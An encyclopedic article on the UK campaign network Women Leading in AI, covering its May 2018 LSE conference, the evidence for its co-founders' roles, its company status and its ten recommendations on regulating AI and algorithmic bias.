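# Women Leading in AI: how the UK network was founded in 2018, and by whom

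## The UK debate on AI in 2018 and the network's first conference

Women Leading in AI is a UK network of women in technology, science, law, business and politics who campaign for fair and accountable artificial intelligence. *About The Alliance for Universal Digital Rights* describes the network, which helped to form that alliance (AUDRi) in 2022, as an "action tank", meaning roughly a think tank that also campaigns. The network shares its name with a one-day conference held at the London School of Economics on 22 May 2018. It is separate from Women in AI, a global volunteer organisation that supports women working in the field, and from Women in AI Ethics, a project that Mia Shah-Dand launched in 2018 with a list of 100 women.

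### The policy setting

The conference took place during a busy spring for AI policy in Westminster. Five weeks earlier, on 16 April, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had published *AI in the UK* (2018). The Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, had appointed the committee in June 2017 to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. Three of the committee's thirteen members were women.

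The committee thought the UK could lead the world in AI if it put ethics first. *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (UK Parliament, 2018) sets out the five principles of its proposed code. AI should serve the common good. It should be intelligible and fair. Nobody should use it to diminish people's data rights or privacy. Every citizen should have a right to the education needed to flourish alongside it. No AI should ever hold the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". The committee judged AI-specific regulation inappropriate "at this stage" and wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in their own sectors, with the code as a possible basis for law later on. Women Leading in AI later asked for considerably more compulsion.

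Much of the debate was about algorithmic bias, which means systematic, unfair differences in how an automated system treats groups of people. An algorithm is a set of steps that turns data into an answer. In machine learning, a computer works out many of those steps from past examples, called training data. If the examples leave out a group or reflect old prejudices, the system will tend to make biased decisions.

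Ansgar Koene, a witness, told the Lords committee that some bias is part of a system's task, as when a hospital system picks out frail patients so that doctors can treat them first. Problems come from bias that is irrelevant to the task and that nobody notices without looking for it. Better data will not always remove it, because an algorithm can worsen, hide or even create bias while it processes the data, as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence told the committee. Another witness cited investigations of COMPAS, a program that several US states used to rate defendants' risk of reoffending. They found that it commonly overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones.

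The committee wanted public money for tools to audit training data, and it wanted developers to come from a mix of gender, ethnic and social backgrounds. The peers reasoned that developers set the parameters of a learning algorithm, and that those choices reflect their beliefs and assumptions. This is close to the argument for a women's network in AI, and the committee made it before the conference met. It leaves open how much a mixed team can do when the fault lies in the data. Kriti Sharma of the software company Sage was more hopeful, telling the peers that a machine might catch bias in people, for instance by flagging a performance review that treats one category of staff differently from another.

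Ministers had not yet answered any of this when the conference met in May. Their reply reached the committee on 28 June, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and the Lords did not debate the report until the autumn (Hansard, *Monday 19th November 2018*, 2018). Like speakers at the conference, Neff (2018) raised gender in *Does AI Have Gender?*, a lecture for the Oxford Internet Institute on 25 June, which argued that a belief in the neutrality of data can hide biased assumptions, especially about women.

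The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law on personal data, began to apply in the UK on 25 May 2018, three days after the conference. It gives people rights over the data that organisations hold about them, and it restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, was responsible for enforcing it.

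The government was also setting up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise it on data and AI. In *Oral evidence* (2019) to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, the Centre's chair, Roger Taylor, said that it had £2.5 million for its next twelve months, that its board had met twice by February 2019, and that it could only advise. The Centre planned to review algorithmic bias in several sectors, including policing, recruitment and finance, and the review would cover auditing. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, was setting up the Ada Lovelace Institute to research the same questions independently.

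### The conference of 22 May 2018

The details of the conference come from one attendee, Alexsis Wintour, chief executive of HumAIn Resources and European chief executive of Marbral Advisory. Digital Jersey published Wintour's account on 5 June as *Meet the female leaders and influencers of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Jersey Finance published the same text with light edits, and only that version gives the date of the conference.

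Wintour wrote enthusiastically and partly for business readers, and a fair share of her piece is advice on bringing AI into a company. She gives no attendance figure, programme or list of funders. She often runs speakers' points into her own comments, so it is hard to tell them apart. She also gets a few names slightly wrong, calling the Fabian Society the "Fabian Institute" and, once, the Ada Lovelace Institute a "Foundation". These are minor problems, but they are a reason not to rely on her exact wording.

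Wintour writes that Dr Allison Gardner, a teaching fellow in bioinformatics at Keele University and a councillor in Newcastle-under-Lyme, organised the event, and that Ivana Bartoletti, who chaired the Fabian Women's Network, chaired the day. She does not mention Reema Patel, the third woman whom later sources call a co-founder. The omission is weak evidence about Patel's role, since an attendee has no particular reason to list everyone who helped behind the scenes.

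Wintour names fourteen other women:

| Where they came from | Name and post | How she appears in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Joanna Bryson, University of Bath | Quoted and photographed |
| | Paula Boddington, University of Oxford | Argument reported |
| | Jade Leung, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Photographed; work recommended |
| Think tanks and foundations | Catherine Colebrook, IPPR | Argument reported |
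| | Eleonora Harwich, Reform | Examples reported; photographed |
| | Imogen Parker, Nuffield Foundation | Four questions reported |
| Trade unions | Kate Bell, Trades Union Congress (TUC) | Argument reported; photographed |
| Industry and public funding for it | Sue Daley, techUK | View reported; photographed |
| | Tabitha Goldstaub, CognitionX | Photographed |
| | Huma Lodhi, Direct Line Group | Photographed |
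| | Zoe Webster, Innovate UK | Photographed |
| Campaigns and training | Holly Rafique, #techmums | Work described |
| | Seyi Akiwowo, Glitch!UK | Work described |
| Parliament | Seema Malhotra MP | Quoted and photographed |

Most of them were clearly speakers at the conference. The only evidence that Goldstaub, Lodhi and Webster spoke is a photograph caption that puts them in a row with Daley and Harwich, which suggests a panel. Rafique and Akiwowo may have spoken, or Wintour may just have liked them as examples.

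Gardner and Bartoletti had drawn on people from several organisations that policymakers were already hearing from. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, and CognitionX, an AI advice company, had sent written evidence to the Lords committee, which cited CognitionX on the need for diverse development teams. The trade association techUK had hosted a round table of small companies for the committee in December 2017.

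Bryson, who taught computing at Bath, argued against treating machines as persons in law. She said human justice deters people because they mind being punished, whereas an AI "doesn't care if it is stuck in solitary confinement", so it is a mistake to generalise from people and assume that an AI can be a legal person. The law can deter a company, which is a legal person that nobody can jail, because a fine hurts its owners and managers. A fine on a program would hurt nobody unless the program's owner had to pay it, and then the law could simply fine the owner. The Lords committee had just found no consensus on whether existing law could cope when an AI system causes harm, and had asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, to provide clarity.

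Colebrook, the chief economist at the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), spoke about who would lose from automation. She cited research suggesting that women are less likely than men to look for different jobs and are less attached to the labour market. In Digital Jersey's version of the argument, this makes women unlikely to retrain for new types of work, and automation could leave them behind because they hold a significant share of low-skilled jobs.

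Wintour does not name the research, and reluctance to change employer is different from reluctance to retrain, since workers can retrain without changing employer. Even so, Colebrook had identified a weakness in official thinking. The Lords committee's main answer to job losses was that retraining would become a "lifelong necessity", with a National Retraining Scheme to help. If women take up retraining less often than men, this policy will help them less. Rafique's organisation, #techmums, addressed a small part of the problem by teaching digital skills to mothers, mostly in disadvantaged areas.

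Bell, who headed the economic and social affairs department at the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, said the UK had poor productivity, growing job insecurity and a high number of people in work, and that technology would not solve all three. Wintour gives the example, which may or may not be Bell's own, that the messaging service Slack replaced email and people now spend more time on Slack. High employment does not easily fit the usual story that robots will abolish work, and the discussion seems to have left open whether AI would bring fewer jobs, more jobs or just different ones. Job insecurity deserves more attention than it got, since a country can keep its employment figures up while the jobs themselves get worse.

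Daley took a more moderate view of automation than the alarming press coverage and described good uses of AI, such as Corti, a system in Denmark that helps emergency call handlers detect whether someone is having a heart attack. Harwich, from the think tank Reform, gave predictive policing and the Serious Fraud Office's use of AI to uncover large-scale bribery at Rolls-Royce as examples from the public sector. In evidence to the Lords, the campaign group Big Brother Watch was more critical of police use of AI. It described Durham Police's work on a system to inform custody decisions, along with other developments, as a "very worrying trend". Durham Constabulary replied that it had gone to considerable lengths to use such tools openly and fairly.

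Boddington's subject was codes of ethics. She was a senior researcher on an Oxford project working towards a code for AI research, and she said the field is interesting because its questions are simple and important but very hard to answer, such as how we live our lives. Wintour also cites Enron, the American energy company, which had a "fabulous code of ethics", ignored it, and overstated its earnings by several hundred million dollars. It is unclear whether the example was Boddington's or Wintour's. It was an uncomfortable one that spring, because the Lords committee had just offered a code of principles and advised against new law, and a code does very little if nobody checks whether people keep to it.

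Parker, who led the Nuffield Foundation's work on justice, citizens and digital society, spoke about the Ada Lovelace Institute while its remit was still being developed. She asked how to build a public evidence base on how data and AI affect individuals, groups and society. She also asked how to give the public a stronger voice in shaping practice, how to make ethics part of developers' everyday work, and how to describe the kind of society people want and lay the foundations for it.

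The evidence base comes first because, without it, a regulator cannot tell whether a system treats women worse than men, and the public has little more than anecdotes to judge by. Parker's last question came up again after the conference, when the Ada Lovelace Institute promised in *Strategy 2020* (2020) to focus on "the types of societies we want to build" ahead of the types of technologies.

Malhotra, the only parliamentarian Wintour names, talked about schools. She said that today's pupils will become leaders at work, and that a good education in AI would leave them familiar with it, connected, curious and ethical in how they use it. The Lords committee had similarly asked for the ethical design and use of AI to be an integral part of the curriculum.

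Some of the day's questions were about bias. Women might be missing from training data because nobody had collected the data, and it was unclear who would check what the machines were learning. People asked what happens when disadvantaged groups have no say in a technology, whether someone should test algorithms for bias, and whether rules should require AI to reflect the diversity of its users. Wintour reports no agreed answers, votes or resolutions. Bryson added that the position of women often resembles that of other disadvantaged groups, and she wanted everyone to take part in the debate.

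### The Fabian Women's Network

Two of the people at the front of the room held office in the Fabian Women's Network, the women's section of the Fabian Society, a think tank on the British left. Malhotra founded the women's network in 2005 and was its president in 2018, when Bartoletti was its chair. The Society helped to found the Labour Party and remains an affiliate, but keeps its editorial, organisational and financial independence, according to a note in Smith (2022).

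Malhotra and Bartoletti had worked together at the Fabian Women's Network for years. Its magazine, *Fabiana* (2013), lists Malhotra as director and Bartoletti as deputy director. In *We know that gender inequality is still rife* (2016), they wrote that equal representation was not enough, and that many women needed to gain power "so they can change the nature of power itself". The thinking behind the conference was close to this, but applied to algorithms instead of political office. The organisation's other work also suited it to the job. It runs a mentoring scheme for women entering public life, and the Fabian Society's *Fabian Women's Network* mentions regular policy discussions and joint campaigns with voluntary groups. AI is now one of its policy topics.

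The overlap shows that the chair could call on an existing circle of politically active women, including a sitting MP. It does not make the conference a Fabian event. Wintour does not say that the Fabian Women's Network hosted or paid for it, and she credits Gardner with organising it and describes her by her university and council posts. The speakers came from an insurer, a trade association and a government agency as well as from the labour movement.

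It is less clear when the conference became a standing network. Wintour urges her readers to join the discussion but mentions no organisation for them to join. RegHorizon's *Ivana Bartoletti*, a speaker profile, dates the network's launch to May 2018, which would make the conference its beginning. However, the profile also dates the network's first report to 2018, while Best Practice AI's *Women Leading in AI puts forth 10 principles for responsible AI* dates it to 2019, so the profile is not a reliable source for dates. Finding Ada's *Dr Allison Gardner* gives only the year, 2018. By the time the report was launched in Parliament, the network was acting under its own name. Bryson and Daley spoke again at the launch.

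## The three co-founders and the evidence for their roles

Most of the public information about Ivana Bartoletti, Allison Gardner and Reema Patel comes from short professional profiles on the websites of conferences, employers and magazines. The subjects or their employers usually write these profiles, and the host trims them to fit. A profile is good evidence of a person's job and of how they wanted to present their work at the time. It is weaker evidence of who founded an organisation, because hosts rarely check such claims.

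### Ivana Bartoletti

Bartoletti was a technical director at the consultancy Deloitte, where she worked on data protection in AI and blockchain projects. She specialises in privacy by design, which means deciding how a system will collect, use and delete personal data before building it. The GDPR made a version of this a legal duty from the week of the conference, which gave companies a new reason to pay for her expertise. However, her Deloitte profile includes an award from 2019, so it does not establish where she worked in May 2018. Her best-documented role that year is chair of the Fabian Women's Network.

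That combination was probably much of what she brought to Women Leading in AI. She could chair meetings and draw on political contacts, and she knew the one area of law that already put binding limits on automated decisions.

The Indigo Press published her book, *An Artificial Revolution: On Power, Politics, and AI*, in 2020. Shortly before publication, RegHorizon described its subject as the social and economic impact of AI. The subtitle puts power first, as she and Seema Malhotra had done in their writing about women in politics. She also co-edited *The AI Book*, a collection from the company Fintech Circle on how AI is changing financial services.

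Bartoletti is now global chief privacy and AI governance officer at Wipro, an Indian IT services company. AI Magazine's *Top100 Women 2026* (2026) ranked her twenty-seventh. She campaigns for tighter rules on AI while working for a company that would have to follow them, which gives her practical knowledge of compliance and a commercial interest in how strict the rules are.

According to the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations discussion forum at which Bartoletti has spoken, she launched AUDRi, the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights, in 2022 with Women Leading in AI and Equality Now. Equality Now is an international organisation that campaigns for the legal rights of women and girls. The Forum describes AUDRi as a global coalition promoting human rights in the digital world. AUDRi is much broader than the UK network, since it is international and covers digital life in general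 as well as AI. The Forum also mentions Bartoletti's background in human rights and her work with the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation.

### Allison Gardner

Gardner came to AI from biology and school teaching. According to Live Forever Club's *Allison Gardner*, she taught in secondary schools for more than 25 years and completed a doctorate in molecular biology during that time. She received the doctorate from Manchester in 2016, according to The Conversation. By 2018 she was teaching bioinformatics, the use of computing to analyse biological data, at Keele University. Her research was on machine learning that predicts disease, and on gender and computing. She later ran Keele's degree apprenticeship in data science.

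So she had built the kind of system the conference was about. In *Creative Industries* (2025), a House of Commons debate, she recalled choosing a small, high-quality dataset for her doctoral model over a large one gathered from whatever was available. She might have failed her PhD if the dataset had been too small, but the model worked better than expected.

Gardner also worked on P7003, a standard on algorithmic bias from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards. The "P" marks a project still in draft. The group's chair was Ansgar Koene, the witness who told the Lords committee that some bias is part of a system's task. The work took seven years, according to *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a notice from Horizon, the research institute where Koene had been a fellow. The IEEE (2025) published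 the finished standard on 24 January 2025 as IEEE 7003-2024.

Koene's distinction runs through the result. The IEEE working group separates "productive bias", which a system needs to do its job, from harmful bias, which feeds inequality. Developers are to record how they have dealt with both in a document called a bias profile. The standard also covers three practical matters:

- how to choose the validation data, meaning the examples that developers use to test a system, so that the test can reveal bias
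- how to set the limits within which the system works properly, and tell users about them
- how to stop users from misreading the output, for instance by taking a correlation for a cause

Suppose a hospital wants a program that predicts heart disease. Its developers would write down which differences between patients the program should respond to and why. They would test it on data from enough women to show whether it misses more cases in women than in men. If all the test patients were over fifty, the developers would have to say so, and a family doctor would then know not to rely on the program for a thirty-year-old. They would also warn doctors that a postcode can predict illness without causing it.

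The law firm DLA Piper called the standard a "landmark" in *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025). Koene went further and said it would provide the accountability needed to show that algorithms are free of negative bias towards protected groups. That claim is too strong, because a developer can follow every step and still build a biased system, and IEEE standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The standard has the more modest benefit of giving auditors a written record to check.

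It is impossible to tell how much of this is Gardner's work, since a working group drafts collectively. JUMP's *Allison Gardner*, a speaker profile, describes her part in P7003 as "providing a framework for Algorithmic Impact Assessments", which are documented checks of how an automated system may affect people. ForHumanity's *Allison Gardner* also lists her work with the British and international standards bodies and her places on the boards of Labour Digital and the campaign group We and AI.

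By October 2023 Gardner was a senior scientific adviser on AI at the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues national guidance on health and social care. She had also worked for the NHS's AI and digital regulations service, which tried to offer advice from several regulators in one place. She told MPs that this was "incredibly difficult" and that staff were still fixing glitches after three years.

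She had already moved some way from the usual discussion of biased data. The summary of a talk she gave for the conference organiser Response-ability.tech mostly covers how people put a system to use: who sets the threshold for raising an alarm, what the screen shows, whether a human can really overrule the system, and what happens to staff skills. A hospital that gets these wrong can do harm even with a well-built program.

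Gardner has been the Labour MP for Stoke-on-Trent South since 4 July 2024, as her UK Parliament page confirms. She joined the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that October. She has also co-chaired the all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal cross-party group. *Gender diversity in the tech sector report 2025* (2025), from BCS, the professional body for computing, calls her the group's chair. In that report, she backed a professional framework for AI that would value ethics, transparency and inclusion as highly as technical skill.

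In her January 2025 speech, she opposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opts out. She wanted developers to seek a licence, perhaps with an exception for academic research, and to disclose what data they use in a form that artists and regulators can understand. She argued that AI companies need good new human work. If artists cannot earn a living, developers will end up training models on other models' output, and quality will fall, a problem known as model collapse.

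The case for disclosure is the strongest, because artists cannot seek redress for a use that nobody has revealed. Her doctoral model is weaker support, because it shows that careful selection can beat indiscriminate collection in a small scientific model, while the large models in dispute have gained a great deal from the quantity of their data. She also rejected outright the idea that regulation inhibits innovation, citing her experience as a researcher and AI ethicist. But some rules plainly do slow some products, and a supporter of regulation can admit that and still think the delay worthwhile.

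In *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), a debate held that March, Gardner welcomed a £500 million government fund for British AI but wanted ministers to be open about who would receive the money and what priorities would guide that choice. She asked what oversight would ensure that recipients used the money as intended and that somebody audited the outcomes. She wanted diversity in the problems the fund tackles as well as the people it supports. She also complained that politicians use "technology", "digital" and "AI" as if they meant the same thing.

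### Reema Patel

Patel specialises in public deliberation, in which ordinary people get the time and information to work through a policy question together. She led the Citizens' Economic Council at the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a charity that runs research and public projects. The council influenced how the Bank of England engages with the public, according to Response-ability.tech's *Reema Patel*. In 2018 she moved to the Nuffield Foundation to help set up the Ada Lovelace Institute.

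The best-known form of public deliberation is the citizens' jury. Organisers choose perhaps twelve to twenty-four people by lot, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the wider population in characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. Over several days the jurors hear witnesses who disagree with each other, question them, and discuss the evidence with the help of a neutral facilitator. They then write recommendations with reasons. The public body that commissioned the jury normally promises to respond, but it does not have to follow the recommendations.

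Juries are useful for a subject like AI because most people have never had a reason to form a view on, say, facial recognition in shops. A jury shows what people conclude once they know more, rather than the first reactions an opinion poll would collect. But twenty people are too few to measure national opinion, and whoever writes the question and picks the witnesses has a lot of influence over the answer.

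Patel worked on the Ada Lovelace Institute's rapid online deliberation about what would make people trust the technologies proposed to help ease COVID-19 restrictions. Anyone who thought the government should not use such technologies at all had to start from a question that assumed their use. Patel also worked on the institute's Citizens' Biometrics Council, which considered technologies that identify people by their bodies, and argued that this kind of public engagement uncovers privilege and power in data systems.

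Patel rose to associate director at the institute and then led deliberative work at the research company Ipsos. The Centre for Science and Policy's profile *Reema Patel*, published in Cambridge, describes her as a policy lead at the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder of research, and a consultant at Elgon Social. Tech Policy Press' *Reema Patel*, her most recent profile, lists her as Elgon Social's founder and chief executive. She also works on the Public Voices in AI project and directs the Global Citizens' Assembly. The profile is undated, so some of these posts may have changed by late 2026.

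If Patel helped to found Women Leading in AI, she would have added this experience, since neither Bartoletti nor Gardner specialised in public participation. She could plausibly have come to the network through Imogen Parker, who asked the conference how to give the public a stronger voice. Parker worked at the Nuffield Foundation, which Patel joined that same year.

### Founder or co-founder

The sources describe the three women's connection with the network in different ways:

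| Person | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoletti | Deloitte, 2019 or later | "co-founded" the network in 2018 |
| | RegHorizon, about 2020 | "Founder"; "launched" it in May 2018 |
| | Internet Governance Forum, 2022 or later | "founder" |
| | AI Magazine, 2026 | "co-founded" |
| Gardner | Finding Ada, undated | "co-founded" it in 2018 |
| | JUMP, undated | "Founder" in the heading, "co-founder" in the text |
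| | Response-ability.tech, undated | "one of the co-founders" |
| Patel | Ada Lovelace Institute, Response-ability.tech, CSaP, Tech Policy Press | No mention of the network |

The difference between "founder" and "co-founder" means little, because a co-founder is a founder and JUMP used both words for Gardner on one page. "Launched in May 2018" is also compatible with "co-founded in 2018", but more precise.

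The RegHorizon and Deloitte texts almost certainly come from one original, probably a biography from Bartoletti or her office, so their rows don't count as separate evidence. RegHorizon describes the network as a "thriving international group of scientists, industry leaders and policy experts" whose report "made waves among tech leaders". Deloitte's text has "thriving international scientists, industry leaders and policy experts" and a report that "caused waves among tech leaders". Both also date the report to 2018, a year too early. Deloitte's version misspells Bartoletti's surname in one place, as if somebody had retyped it.

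Gardner's claim has better outside support. In August 2019 her employer, Keele University, called her a co-founder in *Keele academic discusses women and AI at Chatham House*, a news item about a panel at the London foreign affairs institute. The university's press office may well have taken that detail from Gardner herself, but the item appeared only the year after the network was founded. The account in Digital Jersey, by someone with no evident stake in the matter, also credits her with organising the first conference and names Bartoletti as its chair. AI Magazine still called Bartoletti a co-founder in 2026. There is no good reason to doubt either woman's role.

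Patel's role is much less certain. None of these sources calls her a founder of the network, and no statement from Patel or the network saying so is easy to find. She spoke for the Ada Lovelace Institute at the launch of the report. She also helped to convene a workshop on AI and gender in Cambridge in February 2019, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI and Gender Workshop* again lists her under the institute. These events connect her with the network's subject and its people, but they don't show that she founded it.

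Her profiles don't mention the network, though they do mention her role in founding the Ada Lovelace Institute. The institute places her in its "founding team", CSaP says she "co-founded" it, and Tech Policy Press calls her "a founder". Biographies that give this much attention to founding one organisation might be expected to mention a second. Response-ability.tech published profiles of both women, and only Gardner's refers to the network.

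There are innocent explanations for the network's absence from these biographies. CogX's *Reema Patel* matches the Response-ability.tech text almost word for word, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The institute's staff may have written that text, and an independent research body has reason to leave a campaigning group out of an employee's biography. Later profiles may have dropped the network because her career had moved on.

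The profiles of Bartoletti and Gardner don't rule her out either. "Co-founder" implies at least one other founder, but none of the profiles names one. "One of the co-founders" sounds slightly more natural for a group of three than for a pair, but that is very weak evidence for adding anyone. A founders' list on the network's early website would settle the question.

### Legal form and present status

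Parliament's register of interests, in which MPs must declare certain outside roles, is more reliable than a speaker profile because MPs answer to the House for their entries. Parallel Parliament's *Allison Gardner Financial Disclosures*, a copy of her entries, includes an unpaid role as director of Women Leading in AI, registered on 26 July 2024. The copy appears to be faithful, since UK Parliament (2024) gives the same date and wording for another of her entries, an honorary fellowship at Keele. The directorship entry shows that Gardner still held a post in the network six years after the conference, but it is not evidence of who founded the network.

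There is also a registered company, which is very likely the network, given its name and that Bartoletti is one of its directors. Endole, a business that resells company data, gives the incorporation date as 25 January 2022 in *Women Leading In Artificial Intelligence*. The company is limited by guarantee, a common form for UK non-profits, which means it has no shareholders and its members promise to pay a small sum if it fails.

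The network therefore seems to have operated for more than three and a half years before it had its own company. It acquired one in the year AUDRi began. A company can sign contracts and hold money in its own name, which would have been useful in an international alliance, but the timing may be a coincidence.

Endole reports seven officers and names five directors: Bartoletti, Emma Gibson, Samara Banno, Rebecca Geach and Elizabeth Stocks. It also links Patricia Shaw to the company through her positions elsewhere. If Shaw is the sixth officer, Gardner is the obvious candidate for the seventh, because she has an entry in the register. Even a complete list would not identify the founders, because people can join or leave a group in the years before it incorporates.

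On 30 June 2025 the company had total assets of £874 and owed £586. Its accounts list seven employees, probably the officers themselves, since £874 would not pay even one person's wages for long. Any influence the network had came from its members' time and contacts.

The company applied to be struck off the register on 31 October 2025, and an official notice followed on 11 November. Creditors and others then have at least two months to object before the registrar dissolves the company. In early December 2025 Endole still listed it as active with the application pending, and the outcome is unclear.

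The network may have continued after its company closed, since it had operated without one before. Finding Ada lists a website and a Twitter account for Women Leading in AI, but the listing is old and doesn't show that the network is still active. AI Magazine mentioned the network in 2026, but only as something Bartoletti had co-founded. It is uncertain whether members still meet or campaign under the name.

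## The network's aims and the launch of its first report

Women Leading in AI wanted governments to write binding rules for AI, and it wanted women to have a say in them. "We need to stop churning out algorithms which discriminate against women and minorities," Ivana Bartoletti told the press, according to 7wData's *Women Leading In AI (WLinAI) Demand Tough Controls On Discriminatory Algorithms* (2019), a repost of an article from that year. She called on politicians in the UK and abroad to stop AI acting as "a puppet for men's assumptions and desires".

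She also objected that many people deal with machines through a subservient female assistant. This problem differs from biased data because designers choose to give a voice assistant a woman's name and a meek manner, and a colleague could have told them not to. It is probably the network's best argument for diverse teams.

In 2019, Keele University quoted Allison Gardner as saying that women were the people most likely to suffer from biased AI and should be part of the solution. It is doubtful that women are generally the most likely to suffer, since race mattered most in the COMPAS investigations, for example. But her argument for including women does not depend on this, because people have a good claim to be consulted about a harm even if others suffer more.

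On accountability, the network held that people cannot challenge a decision if they cannot see how it was made. It repeated this in *A global framework to AI transparency* (2022), a session with Equality Now at the Internet Governance Forum. The session warned that opaque algorithms could entrench poverty and discrimination, especially for women of colour.

### The ten recommendations

The network's first report, *10 Principles of Responsible AI*, turned these aims into demands on government. Best Practice AI, an advisory firm that attended the launch, lists all ten. Grouped by aim, they are:

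| Aim | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Regulate the deployment of AI in the way that governments regulate medicines |
| | Set up an AI regulatory function to audit algorithms, investigate complaints and issue fines |
| | Make algorithm impact assessments compulsory for systems that significantly affect individuals |
| | Make public bodies tell citizens when a machine has made a decision, and explain it |
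| Less bias | Create a Certificate of Fairness, with a mark to display it |
| | Reduce the liability of companies that hold the certificate |
| Protection for workers | Make employers publish AI's impact on their workforce and offer retraining |
| | Make them pay into a digital skills fund where they cannot redeploy people |
| Skills and diversity | Audit the skills the country needs for AI |
| | Set up training to match, with a programme for young women and other underrepresented groups |

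Only half of the last recommendation is about diversity, which is surprisingly little for a network of women. Most of the report is about compulsory measures, unlike much of what other organisations were publishing. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 84 sets of AI principles, including the network's. Twenty-four were written by companies and other bodies for their own staff or members, and only ten, including the network's, were aimed at the public sector. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) listed 173 guidelines by April 2020, few of which mentioned oversight or enforcement.

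The medicines proposal is the most ambitious. A drug company must test a new medicine in the laboratory and then on people, usually in three rounds of increasingly large trials. The regulator weighs the benefits against the side effects and licenses the medicine for particular uses. Doctors and patients keep reporting problems afterwards, and the regulator can withdraw the licence. Under a similar system for AI, a company selling software to detect benefit fraud would have to show beforehand that it works and does not wrongly accuse one group more than another. Normally, the people it accuses have to find out and complain.

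The analogy is imperfect because a developer may update a program every week, while a pill stays the same for years. There are also far more programs than medicines, and a regulator that had to run trials on all of them would never finish. A sensible version of the recommendation would cover only uses that can seriously harm people and require new approval only after large changes. The recommendation as listed has neither limit, although its focus on deployment suggests licensing each use of a system instead of each piece of code.

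The proposed regulator is easier to defend. The Information Commissioner's Office could already impose large fines for breaches of the GDPR, but equality law depended heavily on individuals suing, and someone who loses a job to an algorithm seldom knows that it treated her unfairly. In *Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2*, the barristers' chambers Cloisters suggested using data protection law to find out whether an organisation relied on discriminatory data, then bringing a claim under the Equality Act 2010. That is a lot to expect of a rejected applicant, whereas a regulator with the power to audit could examine thousands of decisions at once and fine the company if it found discrimination.

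The same recommendation called for algorithms to be "fully explained to users", which is harder because even developers often cannot fully explain a large machine learning model. But an auditor can measure how a system treats men and women without understanding every step inside it, so the regulator could do most of its work without full explanations.

An impact assessment would come earlier, before an organisation used a system. The organisation would write down what the system decides, whom it affects, what happens when it is wrong and how people can appeal. The GDPR already required something similar for high-risk uses of personal data. Canada went further in 2019 with a binding directive that requires an impact assessment for automated decisions by its federal government. Organisations would assess themselves, so the assessments, like codes of ethics, would be worth much more if a regulator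 checked them.

The duty to notify citizens would apply only to the public sector. If, for example, a council's program refused a woman a hardship grant, the council would have to tell her that a machine made the decision, that it turned her down because she had £6,500 in savings, and that she would have qualified with less than £6,000. She could then correct a wrong figure or apply again later. But she would not learn whether the program refuses women more often than men, because she would see only her own case. The explanation would also help her less if the deciding factor were something she could not change, such as her age.

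The Certificate of Fairness was meant to reward good behaviour. Each industry would define its own criteria, much as food labelling rules differ by product, and a company that met them could display a mark like the British Kitemark for safe goods. It would also face less liability if something went wrong. Certification was an unusual idea at the time: only four of the guidelines compared in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) called for it. (That comparison also counted the guidelines' authors where it could, and found 43 women and 73 men.)

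This is the weakest part of the report. An industry that writes its own criteria has an incentive to make them easy. And if a certified system harms someone and the company owes less, the victim bears more of the loss unless an insurer or the state covers it. The government could limit these problems by reducing fines for certificate holders but not compensation, and by making certificates expire when the system changes. Without those conditions, the reduced liability would weaken the accountability recommended in the rest of the report.

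### Whether diverse teams make fairer systems

The idea that more diverse teams build fairer AI was popular well beyond the network. Nesta, a UK innovation foundation, said that a diverse workforce was needed to reduce the risk of unfair outcomes. Vanian (2019) reported in *How to Fix Artificial Intelligence's Diversity Crisis* that AI Now, a research group at New York University, blamed large flaws in the technology on a lack of diversity among developers and in their data. But a mostly male industry can produce biased systems for other reasons.

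In an invented example, 100 men and 100 equally qualified women apply for jobs at a company, and its managers hire 40 of the men and 20 of the women. The company trains a model on those decisions, and the model recommends 40% of new male applicants and 20% of new female applicants. The model does well by the usual test because it predicts what the managers would have done.

The developers then delete the column that records sex. Suppose that 80 of the women and 10 of the men have worked part-time, and that the managers ignored this and favoured men. Of the 90 people who have worked part-time, the managers hired 20 (16 women and 4 men), or 22%. Of the other 110, they hired 40 (4 women and 36 men), or 36%. The model no longer has data on sex, but it can still learn that people who have worked part-time were hired less often. If it recommends people at those two rates, it will pick about 35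 of every 100 men and 25 of every 100 women.

So half of the gap remains, and the model has also become unfair to men who have worked part-time. With more clues, such as career breaks, hobbies and school names, it could predict sex more accurately and bring back most of the original gap.

Something similar happened at Amazon, which trained a recruitment tool on past hiring that had favoured men, could not fix it, and dropped it, according to a presentation from the Babraham Institute (2020). Reuters, which broke the story in 2018, reported that the tool had marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

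A diverse team might well have helped the invented company. Someone who had worked part-time while raising children could have asked why the model counted part-time work against people, or why the company treated managers' old decisions as a measure of merit. These valuable questions are easiest to ask before the system exists. But nobody on the team could have known by intuition that the rates were 35 and 25. They would have had to count, and an all-male team would have got the same answer by counting.

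The auditor also needs enough cases to count. If hiring were even-handed, a gap as large as 40 against 20 out of 100 would arise by chance only two or three times in a thousand, but a gap of 4 against 2 out of 10 could easily be luck. The auditor also needs to know each applicant's sex, so the company should keep that information for testing even if the model never uses it. A real auditor would also have to check that the men and women were equally qualified, which the example assumes.

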